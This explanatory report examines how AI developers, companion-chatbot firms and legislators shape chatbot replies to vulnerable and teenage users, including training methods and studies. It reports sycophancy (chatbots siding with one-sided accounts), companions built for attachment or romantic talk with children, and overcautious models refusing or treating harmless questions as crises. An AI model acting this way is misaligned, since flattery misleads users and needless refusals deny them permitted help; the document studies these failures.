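The first commitment changes the balance most. With adults, OpenAI weighs safety against the freedom to use the tool as they like, but with a fifteen-year-old, the model is supposed to put safety first. It should take extra care over self-harm, romantic roleplay, dangerous activities, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. If a girl asks for help hiding her weight loss from her parents, for example, the model should refuse and encourage her to involve a trusted adult. The American Psychological Association, the main US professional body for psychologists, reviewed an early draft.

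The August 2026 update tightened the rules on attachment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the model should not use romantic language with under-18s, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, it also shouldn't call itself a friend. The model may therefore tell an adult that closeness to a chatbot is natural, but with a teenager it should act as a tool and keep its distance.

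Outside the model itself, OpenAI has added break reminders, parental controls to turn the service off during set hours, and notifications to parents in limited high-risk situations, which now include eating disorders. These apply only if the company knows who the user is. It places users in the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. In December 2025, OpenAI said it would default to the under-18 version when unsure and let adults prove their age.

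Suppose one user in ten is a minor, and the system classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults correctly. Of every 100 users, 9 minors and 9 adults would get the teen version, so half its users would be adults. One minor would still get the adult version. A stricter threshold would catch that minor but misplace more adults. The mistake is trivial for an adult who wants help with a spreadsheet, but an isolated adult who relies on ChatGPT for comfort might find it suddenly colder and not know why.

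### Anthropic's reliance on judgement

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. It contains fewer worked cases than the Model Spec and relies more on the model's judgement. One reason it gives is that training Claude always to recommend professional help, even when this did the person no good, might teach it the broader lesson that protecting itself matters more than meeting the person's needs.

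The constitution permits Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship adds to their lives. Claude can give emotional support to a person who relies on it, while showing that it cares about them having other good sources of support. This reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. Companies that build on Claude can give it a different name and personality, but they can't direct it to manipulate users against their interests, deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or withhold basic safety information when a life is in danger.

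Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults, but minors may still reach Claude, especially through other companies' products. The constitution therefore directs Claude to adapt when there are signs that a user is young and to avoid guessing someone's age from weak evidence. OpenAI instead defaults to the under-18 version when unsure of a user's age. The Claude app also has a classifier that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm risk and triggers a banner with helplines.

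OpenAI defends detailed rules by arguing that intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values. A public rule lets people tell whether an odd reply is a mistake or a policy, and argue about the policy. That seems right for cases where the line is clear to everyone, such as a chatbot declaring its love to a fourteen-year-old. An outsider can test for that, but testing for "the reliance a person would endorse on reflection" requires knowing the person. Anthropic's worry is stronger where a rule is easy to follow and does little good, as with automatic referrals. OpenAI rejects the bare referral too, so the two companies agree on that case.

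### What companion companies have written down

Companion chatbot companies' public rules mostly cover what people may create or post. For example, Character.AI's guidelines prohibit characters and content that promote self-harm, but this rule doesn't specify how a permitted character should reply when a user says that life is pointless.

Its clearest rule concerns minors. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day and lowered the limit in stages. It also introduced age checks and kept other features for minors, such as interactive stories. The phase-out gave attached teenagers some time to adjust, but a few weeks is short for someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

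Luka restricts Replika to adults, but in 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company €5 million, partly because Replika had no effective age verification when the authority examined it in 2023.

Meta's internal standards for its chatbots allowed behaviour that parents could not have discovered by reading its public policies. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of these standards, which allowed the chatbots to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. It then said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers and to direct them to expert resources instead. In January 2026 it announced a pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters.

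Press reports in 2025 quoted instructions for Ani, an animated companion made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The instructions described Ani as a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user. If the reports are accurate, xAI instructed Ani to behave in almost exactly the way OpenAI prohibits.

These companies generally have not disclosed which replies the raters preferred, which measures they used to choose between models, or how they tested long conversations. Those details would matter most to a vulnerable user. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test companions for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The answers to such orders are not automatically public.

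### The legal minimum

New York's AI companion law has applied since 5 November 2025. It covers systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and sustain a personal dialogue. An operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human. It must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

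California's act, Senate Bill 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines companion chatbots by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, a definition that could well include general assistants. Operators may let a companion chatbot talk to users only if they maintain a protocol to prevent it from producing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must disclose that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages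 or $1,000 per violation.

The California and New York acts both require far less than the Model Spec. The reply that OpenAI rejects includes a disclaimer and a helpline number, so it contains the referral that both acts require. From July 2027, operators in California must also report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. That figure will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more people in crisis, better detection, or a chatbot that gives the helpline number whenever someone sounds sad.

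The duties towards minors also depend on what the operator knows about users' ages. A company that estimates ages, as OpenAI does, takes on more duties than one that never asks, which gives companies a reason not to find out. An earlier version of the bill would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more engagement or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed that clause, so the final act has no direct rule against the kind of training that Chai described.

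China's draft measures on human-like interactive services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025, went further than the American acts. They would have barred providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a human would have had to take over the conversation, and the provider would have had to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers would also have had to remind users to pause after two hours, obtain a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors, and let users leave without obstruction. Neither American act directly addresses what happens when a user tries to leave. The draft shows what the regulator was aiming for, but the final measures, in force since July 2026, may differ in detail.

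Human takeover could save someone who would not call a helpline. It also requires the company to monitor intimate conversations, and some people will say less if they expect a stranger to read them or a relative to get a call. California and New York leave it to the user to call for help, which protects privacy but helps least when the user can no longer bring themselves to call.

### Who should decide?

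OpenAI argues for leaving adults as much choice as safety allows. If it trained models to obey or ignore instructions based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A widower who wants to spend his evenings with an affectionate character knows more about his life than anyone at OpenAI does, and he may have judged the alternatives worse.

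But a person's wishes in a crisis can differ sharply from their usual ones. The user who wants to fly to Iceland after two sleepless nights might be appalled by that choice a week later. In some places, psychiatric patients can record in advance how they want others to treat them during an episode. A chatbot could offer something similar by asking users, while they are well, whether it should challenge them in a crisis and whom it should suggest they call. This would respect their choices better than obeying every message. It wouldn't help users who never expected to become ill, so the chatbot would still need a default.

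Clinicians have a good claim to write that default because, unlike most software engineers, they have seen what happens when someone argues with a delusion or responds cheerfully to a suicidal disclosure. A psychiatrist can say that a reply is likely to deepen dependence, but how much dependence is acceptable in exchange for an evening's relief from loneliness is a question of values that medical training doesn't settle. Clinical advice can also depend on help that the user doesn't have. The American Psychological Association's chief executive, whom OpenAI quotes, wants young people's use of AI to be thoroughly supervised and discussed with trusted adults, but some teenagers turn to a chatbot because they have no such adult.

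Developers can reply that somebody has to turn all this into thousands of particular decisions, and that they see the failures first. OpenAI revised its Spec in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026, faster than most legislatures could amend an act. Anyone in the company can propose a change, dozens of people have written parts of it, and the public can comment. But the company makes the final decision, and it earns money from the people its decisions affect. When ChatGPT for Teens appeared, Meetali Jain, director of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, objected that nobody could hold OpenAI to its word if it policed itself (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*). Publishing the Spec partly answers this objection because critics can now point to a broken promise, though they still lack the training records they would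 need to prove one.

Legislators can compel disclosure, and their rules reach companies that publish nothing. They also answer to voters, unlike clinicians and developers. Because courts need something definite to enforce, legislators tend to require notices and referral protocols, but a chatbot can comply with all of these and still be cold or harmful in other ways. If legislators write broader duties, they risk removing the product altogether. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a second bill, which would have barred companion chatbots for minors if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms, because he feared it would amount to a total ban.

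Some people would welcome that ban. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, says social AI companions "are not safe for kids" because companies design them to create attachment and dependency. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports his statement alongside the view that teenagers also need safe spaces to use these tools.

The case for letting legislators decide is strongest for children. A thirteen-year-old's choice carries less weight than an adult's. A company that voluntarily turns away young users may also lose them to one that doesn't, so only a rule that applies to every company protects the careful ones. For adults, the law seems better suited to requiring disclosure and a minimum standard for emergencies than to deciding how affectionate a chatbot may be. Beyond that minimum, clinicians should have the most say over replies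 in a crisis, and users over ordinary companionship. The developer would still have to tell the two situations apart, often from a few lines of text.

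## How is a written target turned into training?

To train a model on a written target such as "support the user's relationships with other people", a developer has to find conversations to which it applies, decide which replies meet it, and turn those decisions into example replies, comparisons or scores that can be used to update the model's weights. A mistake in any of these steps affects what the model learns, even if the target itself is sound.

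### OpenAI's five steps

OpenAI describes a five-step process for its work on sensitive conversations. It maps the kinds of harm that could occur, measures them, checks its definitions with outside experts, trains the model and adjusts the product, and then measures again.

OpenAI puts the definitions into *taxonomies*, detailed guides to the features of sensitive conversations and to ideal and undesired replies. One covers signs of psychosis and mania, as well as milder problems such as an isolated delusion. Another distinguishes healthy use from emotional reliance. Such guides have to settle points that the Model Spec leaves open. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to, not replace, the good things people give them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. A rater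 needs to know whether the reply would still count as ideal without that question.

The relevant conversations are hard to measure because they are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other messages. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms per million messages, so only about 8% of the messages it flags will be real cases. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss too many people. But if a developer trained a model to reply cautiously to the flagged messages without checking them first, the model would mostly learn to treat ordinary users as though they were ill.

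At least 170 clinicians from OpenAI's network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, who have practised in 60 countries, worked on the October 2025 update. They wrote ideal replies, rated other replies, analysed the model's replies from a clinical point of view and gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies in serious mental-health situations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, depending on the type of situation.

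For the retest, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using language models to grade replies against the company's policies. OpenAI has since made the tests for mental health and emotional reliance part of its standard checks before a release. A retest also has to cover behaviour that nobody meant to change, because all of the model's behaviour depends on the same weights. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the rate of made-up answers on a factual quiz rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI doesn't link this small rise to the mental-health work, but a team that checked only its new targets would have missed it.

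A weakness of this process is that the same taxonomies guide both training and measurement. If a taxonomy wrongly classes some warm but useless replies as ideal, training will produce more of them and the retest score will rise.

### When clinicians disagree

Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable 71–77% of the time, a level of reliability OpenAI calls "fair". Much of this agreement could arise by chance. Two people labelling replies at random would agree 50% of the time if each called half of them desirable, and 68% of the time if each called eight in ten desirable.

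The effect on training depends on why the clinicians disagree. Suppose each reply has a correct label, and each clinician independently chooses it with probability *p*. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 74%, the middle of OpenAI's range, then gives a *p* of about 0.85. About 15 in 100 labels would be wrong, but a majority vote of three clinicians would cut this to about 6. A company can therefore reduce errors of this kind by paying for more ratings.

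More ratings would not help if the clinicians want different things from a chatbot. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Only about 27% of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the replies, and the rest came from differences between the raters and from chance. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

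The psychiatrists disagreed most about how clearly a chatbot should state its limits. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A colleague thought it enough for the reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. In 163 of the 170 cases where the colleague gave a 4, the stricter psychiatrist gave a 2. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's view, and a model might get that score with a weak disclaimer.

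Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can't represent the profession, and they rated isolated replies with no other information about the user. Still, the study shows that averaging ratings can hide a choice that someone should make openly. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their approach before rating, and that developers keep ratings from different approaches separate. A detailed taxonomy could also settle the question of disclaimers in advance. Raters would then agree more often, but this would only show that they had followed the guide.

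### From labels to weights

Labels change a model through a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the labels call for. Training adjusts the weights to make this number smaller. For example replies, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next token, given the conversation and the reply so far)

A *token* is a word or part of a word, N is the number of tokens in the example replies, and p is the probability the model gave to the token the expert wrote. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for a model's first training on general text. In fine-tuning, developers commonly count only the tokens of the reply.

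Suppose an expert's reply begins "That sounds lonely", and the model gave "lonely" a probability of 1% after "That sounds". This token adds 4.6 to the sum, whereas at a probability of 90% it would add only 0.1. Training lowers the sum, so it makes "lonely" more likely in conversations like this one. But the formula doesn't weight words by their clinical importance, so the model learns the expert's favourite phrases as well as their judgement. It also learns nothing directly about replies the expert would have rejected.

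Comparisons supply that missing information. The reward model's standard formula for turning two scores into a predicted choice is known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

The formula assumes that a rater perceives the value of each reply with some random error and picks whichever seems better. It is exact only if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually build the reward model by modifying a language model to output a single number. The loss for each pair of replies is −log P(chosen beats rejected). This loss is 1.31 if the reward model scores the rejected reply one point higher, and 0.31 if it scores the chosen reply one point higher.

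The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score wouldn't change the result. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a reply is safe. If both replies in a pair encourage a delusion, one is still marked as better, and the reward model learns to give that one a higher score.

Under this formula, the gap between two replies' scores shrinks as clinicians disagree more. If 95 of 100 clinicians prefer reply a, the best-fitting gap is log(95/5), or 2.9 points. If only 60 prefer it, the gap is log(60/40), or 0.4. When the gap is that small, other parts of the reward, such as how much users liked the reply, can easily outweigh the clinicians' judgement in training. If the pattern in Jafari and colleagues' study holds more widely, this will happen most often in conversations about suicide and psychosis.

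### Two goals in one reward

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, found that ordinary raters often can't tell when a pleasant reply is a bad one. This makes it more important to treat what users like and what does them good as separate goals. GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The friend and therapist replies were both more soothing than the default, but the friend replies more often endorsed the user's account of what had happened and who was to blame, while the therapist replies more often offered another way of seeing it.

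A majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Lay raters also found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. Chi and colleagues looked only at first replies and did not measure later outcomes. The user's account is also sometimes right. Even so, a reward based on lay preference would do little to train the chatbot to behave like the therapist.

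A developer can add a second score for wellbeing, perhaps from clinicians, and combine the two:

reward = (1 − w) × user preference + w × wellbeing

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on wellbeing, and 1 − w is the weight on user preference. Suppose a user writes that her boyfriend forgot their anniversary. In reply A, the chatbot tells her that he obviously doesn't value her. In reply B, it says this must have hurt and asks whether he knows how much the day meant to her. With invented scores, A gets 0.8 for user preference and 0.3 for wellbeing, and B gets 0.6 and 0.9. The reward is 0.8 − 0.5w for A and 0.6 + 0.3w for B, so B gets the higher reward when w exceeds 0.25.

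How sharply the behaviour reverses at that point depends on β, Zeng and colleagues' symbol for the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each reply a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β). The table assumes that A and B are the only possible replies and were equally likely before training.

| Weight on wellbeing | Reward for A | Reward for B | Share of B, weak penalty (β = 0.01) | Share of B, strong penalty (β = 0.1) |
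|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 2% | 40% |
| 0.24 | 0.680 | 0.672 | 31% | 48% |
| 0.26 | 0.670 | 0.678 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 98% | 60% |

With the weak penalty, raising the weight from 0.20 to 0.30 changes the chatbot from nearly always blaming the boyfriend to almost never doing so, even if the written target stays the same. With the strong penalty, the change is much more gradual, but the chatbot still gives the worse reply 40% of the time at the better weight.

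Errors in the scores can have the same effect as a change in the weight. If raters overlook that reply A has taken sides, and give it 0.5 for wellbeing instead of 0.3, the threshold weight rises from 0.25 to 0.33. A developer who had settled on 0.30 would then be rewarding A without knowing it. A weighted sum also lets a high preference score make up for harm. At a weight of 0.30, a reply as bad for the user as A would beat B if its preference score rose above 0.86, and reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring replies. A developer could instead reject every reply below a minimum wellbeing score, however high its preference score, and choose by preference among the rest. Setting the minimum would be just as much of a judgement as setting the weight.

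Anthropic emphasised pushing back when it trained Claude Haiku 4.5. In testing, this could feel excessive to users, so Anthropic reduced the tendency in Claude Opus 4.5. When the two models had to continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, Haiku corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 10%. Anthropic thinks the training change likely explains Opus's lower score.

### Anthropic's guidance study

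Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) follows one problem from real conversations to new training data. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier identified 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About three quarters concerned health, careers, relationships or money.

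Another automated classifier measured sycophancy by whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped the user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

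Anthropic chose to work on relationships, which had a lower rate of sycophancy than spirituality but more sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, and 25% of those were sycophantic. That comes to about 1,100 conversations, or a third of all the sycophantic ones.

Anthropic then looked for what triggered the sycophancy. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. These rounded figures don't quite fit together, since they imply an overall rate of about 10%. If pushback had the same effect on every topic, the extra pushback would add only about half a percentage point to the rate for relationships, so most of the difference must come from something else. Anthropic also suggests that Claude gets only one side of the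 story, which seems a more promising explanation.

Anthropic identified the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying large amounts of one-sided detail, and used them to build synthetic relationship scenarios for training. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well each reply followed Claude's constitution. No human has to rate each pair, so Anthropic can produce a great many. The method also avoids training directly on users' private conversations.

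Anthropic tested the new models by having them continue conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. This technique, called *prefilling*, gives a model an earlier conversation as if it were its own. Models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said already, so avoiding sycophancy is harder than in a new conversation. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 explained that the texts were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

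The rate also fell in other kinds of guidance, although the new scenarios were all about relationships. The model may have learned more generally to keep its position under pressure, or some other change in the new model may have caused the whole improvement. Anthropic makes no causal claim, because many things change between models and it had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the scenarios. Training two copies of a smaller model, one with the scenarios and one without, would cost less and give a much clearer answer.

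Claude wrote the replies and also did nearly all the judging. It graded the replies for training, and an older version of Claude measured sycophancy in the study. Anthropic staff checked a small subset of the grades by hand. If Claude doesn't recognise a subtle form of flattery, the training will leave it in place and the measurements will probably miss it.

### PsychoSafe, an open example

The large companies don't publish their training examples, but Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) describe theirs in detail in *PSYCHOSAFE*. To teach a model to turn down dangerous requests in a supportive way, they gathered 54,109 potentially harmful prompts from 16 public safety datasets and selected five areas where a brief psychological intervention might help: suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons, and violence.

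Barmina and colleagues then wrote 14 replies by hand, based on established methods such as psychological first aid and motivational interviewing, and a psychology expert reviewed them. Each reply declines the request, offers a short calming or self-help step, refers the user to outside help, and closes with encouragement. Matching these replies to prompts in the same area produced 8,019 pairs. They set aside 1,000 pairs for validation and testing and trained on the other 7,019, so each handwritten reply was paired with about 500 different training prompts on average.

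The trained model, Qwen 3.5 27B, normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the handwritten replies came without any. To match that format, a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, received each prompt with its finished reply and wrote reasoning that could have led to it. The fine-tuning loss was applied to both the reasoning and the reply. Because the reasoning always starts from an answer already chosen, the model gets no practice in deciding whether that answer suits the user.

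Barmina and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the original, and with the original given a long system prompt explaining the whole approach. Another language model graded replies to 500 prompts kept out of the training data.

| | Original model | Original with PsychoSafe prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the request | 90.6% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Refers to outside help | 64.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
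| Uses a psychological strategy (1–5) | 3.38 | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Fits the user's situation (1–5) | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
| Overall (0–100) | 71.9 | 92.0 | 82.7 |

Fine-tuning made refusals and referrals almost universal, but the replies fitted the user's situation less well than before any training. The model sometimes treated factual or harmless questions as crises, or mistook victims or witnesses for people planning an offence. The loss formula helps to explain these errors. When 500 prompts share one target reply, the easiest way to make that reply more probable is to learn its text and the topic it belongs to. Details of the individual prompt hardly help, so training does little to make the model use them.

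The fine-tuned model also did badly on XSTest, a benchmark that pairs harmless questions with similar-looking unsafe ones. It refused only 17% of the unsafe requests, compared with 59% for the original model. Barmina and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't carry over well to requests outside the five areas. Yet on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of risk, the model complied with practically no harmful requests. These results are hard to reconcile, though part of the gap may be because different judge models scored the two benchmarks.

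The study's two human annotators agreed closely on whether a reply refused or gave a referral, but only weakly on whether it used a psychological strategy or fitted the situation. The prompts were single messages in English, and the helplines were American and British. The study didn't test whether the replies helped anyone, but it does show that a developer can meet a target such as "always refer" almost perfectly and still produce a chatbot whose replies are less attentive to the person.

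### What is handled outside the weights

PsychoSafe's best overall result came from a system prompt, with no training. But the prompt made the model more cautious in general, and the share of harmless XSTest questions it refused rose from 13% to 24%. Anthropic guides Claude through both its system prompt and its training, and publishes the prompts for its own app. It runs its tests on suicide and self-harm without the system prompt to see how the model behaves by itself.

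Anthropic's crisis classifier also flags fiction that centres on suicide or self-harm, so novelists will see its helpline banner too, but this inconveniences them very little. The company ThroughLine maintains the banner's directory of verified helplines in more than 170 countries. Looking up a helpline with software works better than training the model to supply one, because a model trained on a fixed set of replies may give an American number to someone in Kenya, or a number that has since changed. A separate banner also lets the chatbot use its reply for something else.

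OpenAI's October 2025 account gives no separate results for rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models. A user who is used to one model's manner may find that it changes just after they confide something. OpenAI also said in 2025 that a small team of people reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and that it may report an imminent threat to the police. It was not reporting self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

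All of these measures can miss a danger that only becomes clear across several conversations. A user might write on Monday that nobody would miss them, and on Thursday ask a factual question about a medicine in a new chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced *safety summaries*, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and they are separate from its ordinary memory. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use this context, so the summaries' effect depends partly on the model's weights.

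OpenAI reports that safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others in internal tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations. Related updates to policy and training brought gains of 50% and 16% respectively within single long conversations. OpenAI does not give the rates of safe replies before and after. If these are relative gains, a 50% improvement means the earlier rate was at most 67%, since the new rate can't exceed 100%.

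Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary can affect the user's later conversations. If a summary recorded a novelist's plot as the novelist's own intention, ChatGPT might answer an innocent question about medicines with a helpline number, and the novelist might not know why. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time but does not say how long.

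## When should the chatbot refuse, refer the user to other help, or keep talking?

Training can make a chatbot refer distressed users to other help almost every time, as PsychoSafe did. The developer still has to decide when the chatbot should refer a user and what else it should say. Suppose a user writes late at night: "I can't see the point any more. Help me write to my sister. I want her to take the dog, and to know none of this is her fault." Giving away a pet and saying goodbye are well-known warning signs of suicide, though the message doesn't mention it. The chatbot could respond in four ways.

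| Response | How it might read | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | The user has hinted at something painful, gets nothing back and may not try again with anyone |
| Partial help within limits | "I won't write a goodbye, but I can help you tell your sister how bad things have got." | The chatbot treats this as a writing task and never asks whether the user is in danger |
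| Referral | "You may be in danger. Please contact a crisis line now, or ask your sister to come over." | The user doesn't do it, and the chatbot has nothing else to offer |
| Supportive engagement | "That sounds unbearable. Are you thinking about ending your life?" | The user keeps confiding in software that can't come round and sit with them |

A single reply can combine refusal, referral and further conversation. For example, the chatbot could ask directly about suicide, give a crisis line and offer to help with a different message to the sister.

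### Rewarding help within limits

OpenAI traditionally trained its models to answer a request in full if they judged it acceptable and to refuse it otherwise. This made them sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answering a technical question about igniting fireworks material, then refusing a blunter request for the same information.

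*Safe-completion* training judges the reply instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose between answering fully, giving general guidance without dangerous detail, and declining with a reason and some alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, two reward models score each reply from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s), and the training multiplies the scores:

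reward = h × s

Helpfulness can be direct, when the reply does what the user asked, or indirect, when it supports the user's wellbeing and goals in some other way. The table uses invented scores to apply the formula to the message about the dog, and compares the formula with a simple reward for refusing.

| Reply | h | s | Reward for refusing | h × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the goodbye as asked | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
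| Refuses flatly | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Declines and gives only a helpline number | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Declines, asks about danger, gives the number and offers to help tell the sister how bad things are | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

A reward for refusing scores the last reply no higher than the flat refusal. Multiplying the safety score s by the helpfulness score h also avoids a weakness of the weighted sum in the previous section, because a reply with s = 0 scores zero however helpful it is. When s is above zero, greater helpfulness can still make up for lower safety. A slightly unsafe reply with s = 0.7 and h = 1 scores 0.7, which beats a perfectly safe one with h = 0.6.

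Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in whether they used refusal or safe-completion training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%; the rest were ties. But the reviewers saw only prompts about illicit behaviour. The larger automated tests added topics such as sexual content, hate speech and private information, and the paper doesn't list self-harm or emotional distress among them.

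The results may not carry over to users in distress. Under OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour, the model should disengage with a courteous refusal once a user states a clear intention to do harm. That is sensible when the user wants to blow up a building, but OpenAI's Model Spec requires the model to stay engaged with a user who wants to die.

OpenAI used safe completions in GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. It has since released GPT-6 models, and we can't tell from the 2025 paper whether these are trained on the same reward. The general approach has spread, at least in research. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives, and proposes a variant that keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive.

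### Can a refusal itself do harm?

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, use the term *abrupt refusal secondary harm* for the distress a chatbot can cause by cutting off an emotional conversation for safety reasons. The harm is "secondary" because it comes from the protective measure. They argue that people who confide in a chatbot can come to trust it much as they would trust a person. Then, just when someone has disclosed the most, a scripted safety message replaces the chatbot's warm tone. A user with a history of rejection may take this as another rejection, feel ashamed and stop looking for help anywhere. For similar reasons, therapists regard suddenly ending a patient's therapy as abandonment.

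Ni and Yang propose a *Compassionate Completion Standard*, which turns a refusal into a series of steps. The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis. When it detects a risk, it slows the conversation down, acknowledges the user's feelings and says in plain language that a safety rule may limit what it can say about the topic. It then offers two to four options, such as a calming exercise, a message to someone the user trusts or a plan for calling a helpline. It takes responsibility for the limit, helps plan the next step, checks that the user agrees and explains how the conversation can resume.

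The evidence for this is thin, as Ni and Yang acknowledge. It consists of user reports, including an anonymous post on the Chinese social network RedNote, and an analogy with attachment theory and psychotherapy. They call their standard a hypothesis and want randomised trials, partly to find out whether the gentler steps prolong dangerous conversations. The order of the stages also looks wrong for an emergency, because the helpline first appears in the fifth. Ni and Yang also suggest a closing line inviting users to come back and "keep building on what's working", which might also serve a company's commercial interest in keeping them as users.

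Interviews lend the idea some support. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. When one user remarked that alcohol tired him more as he got older, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He felt watched and no longer felt it was on his side. Others described shame, anger or the loss of a friend. Softening the refusal did not always help. One woman preferred blunt refusals because she could at least recognise them, whereas stock phrases inside a warm reply made her distrust the chatbot she relied on.

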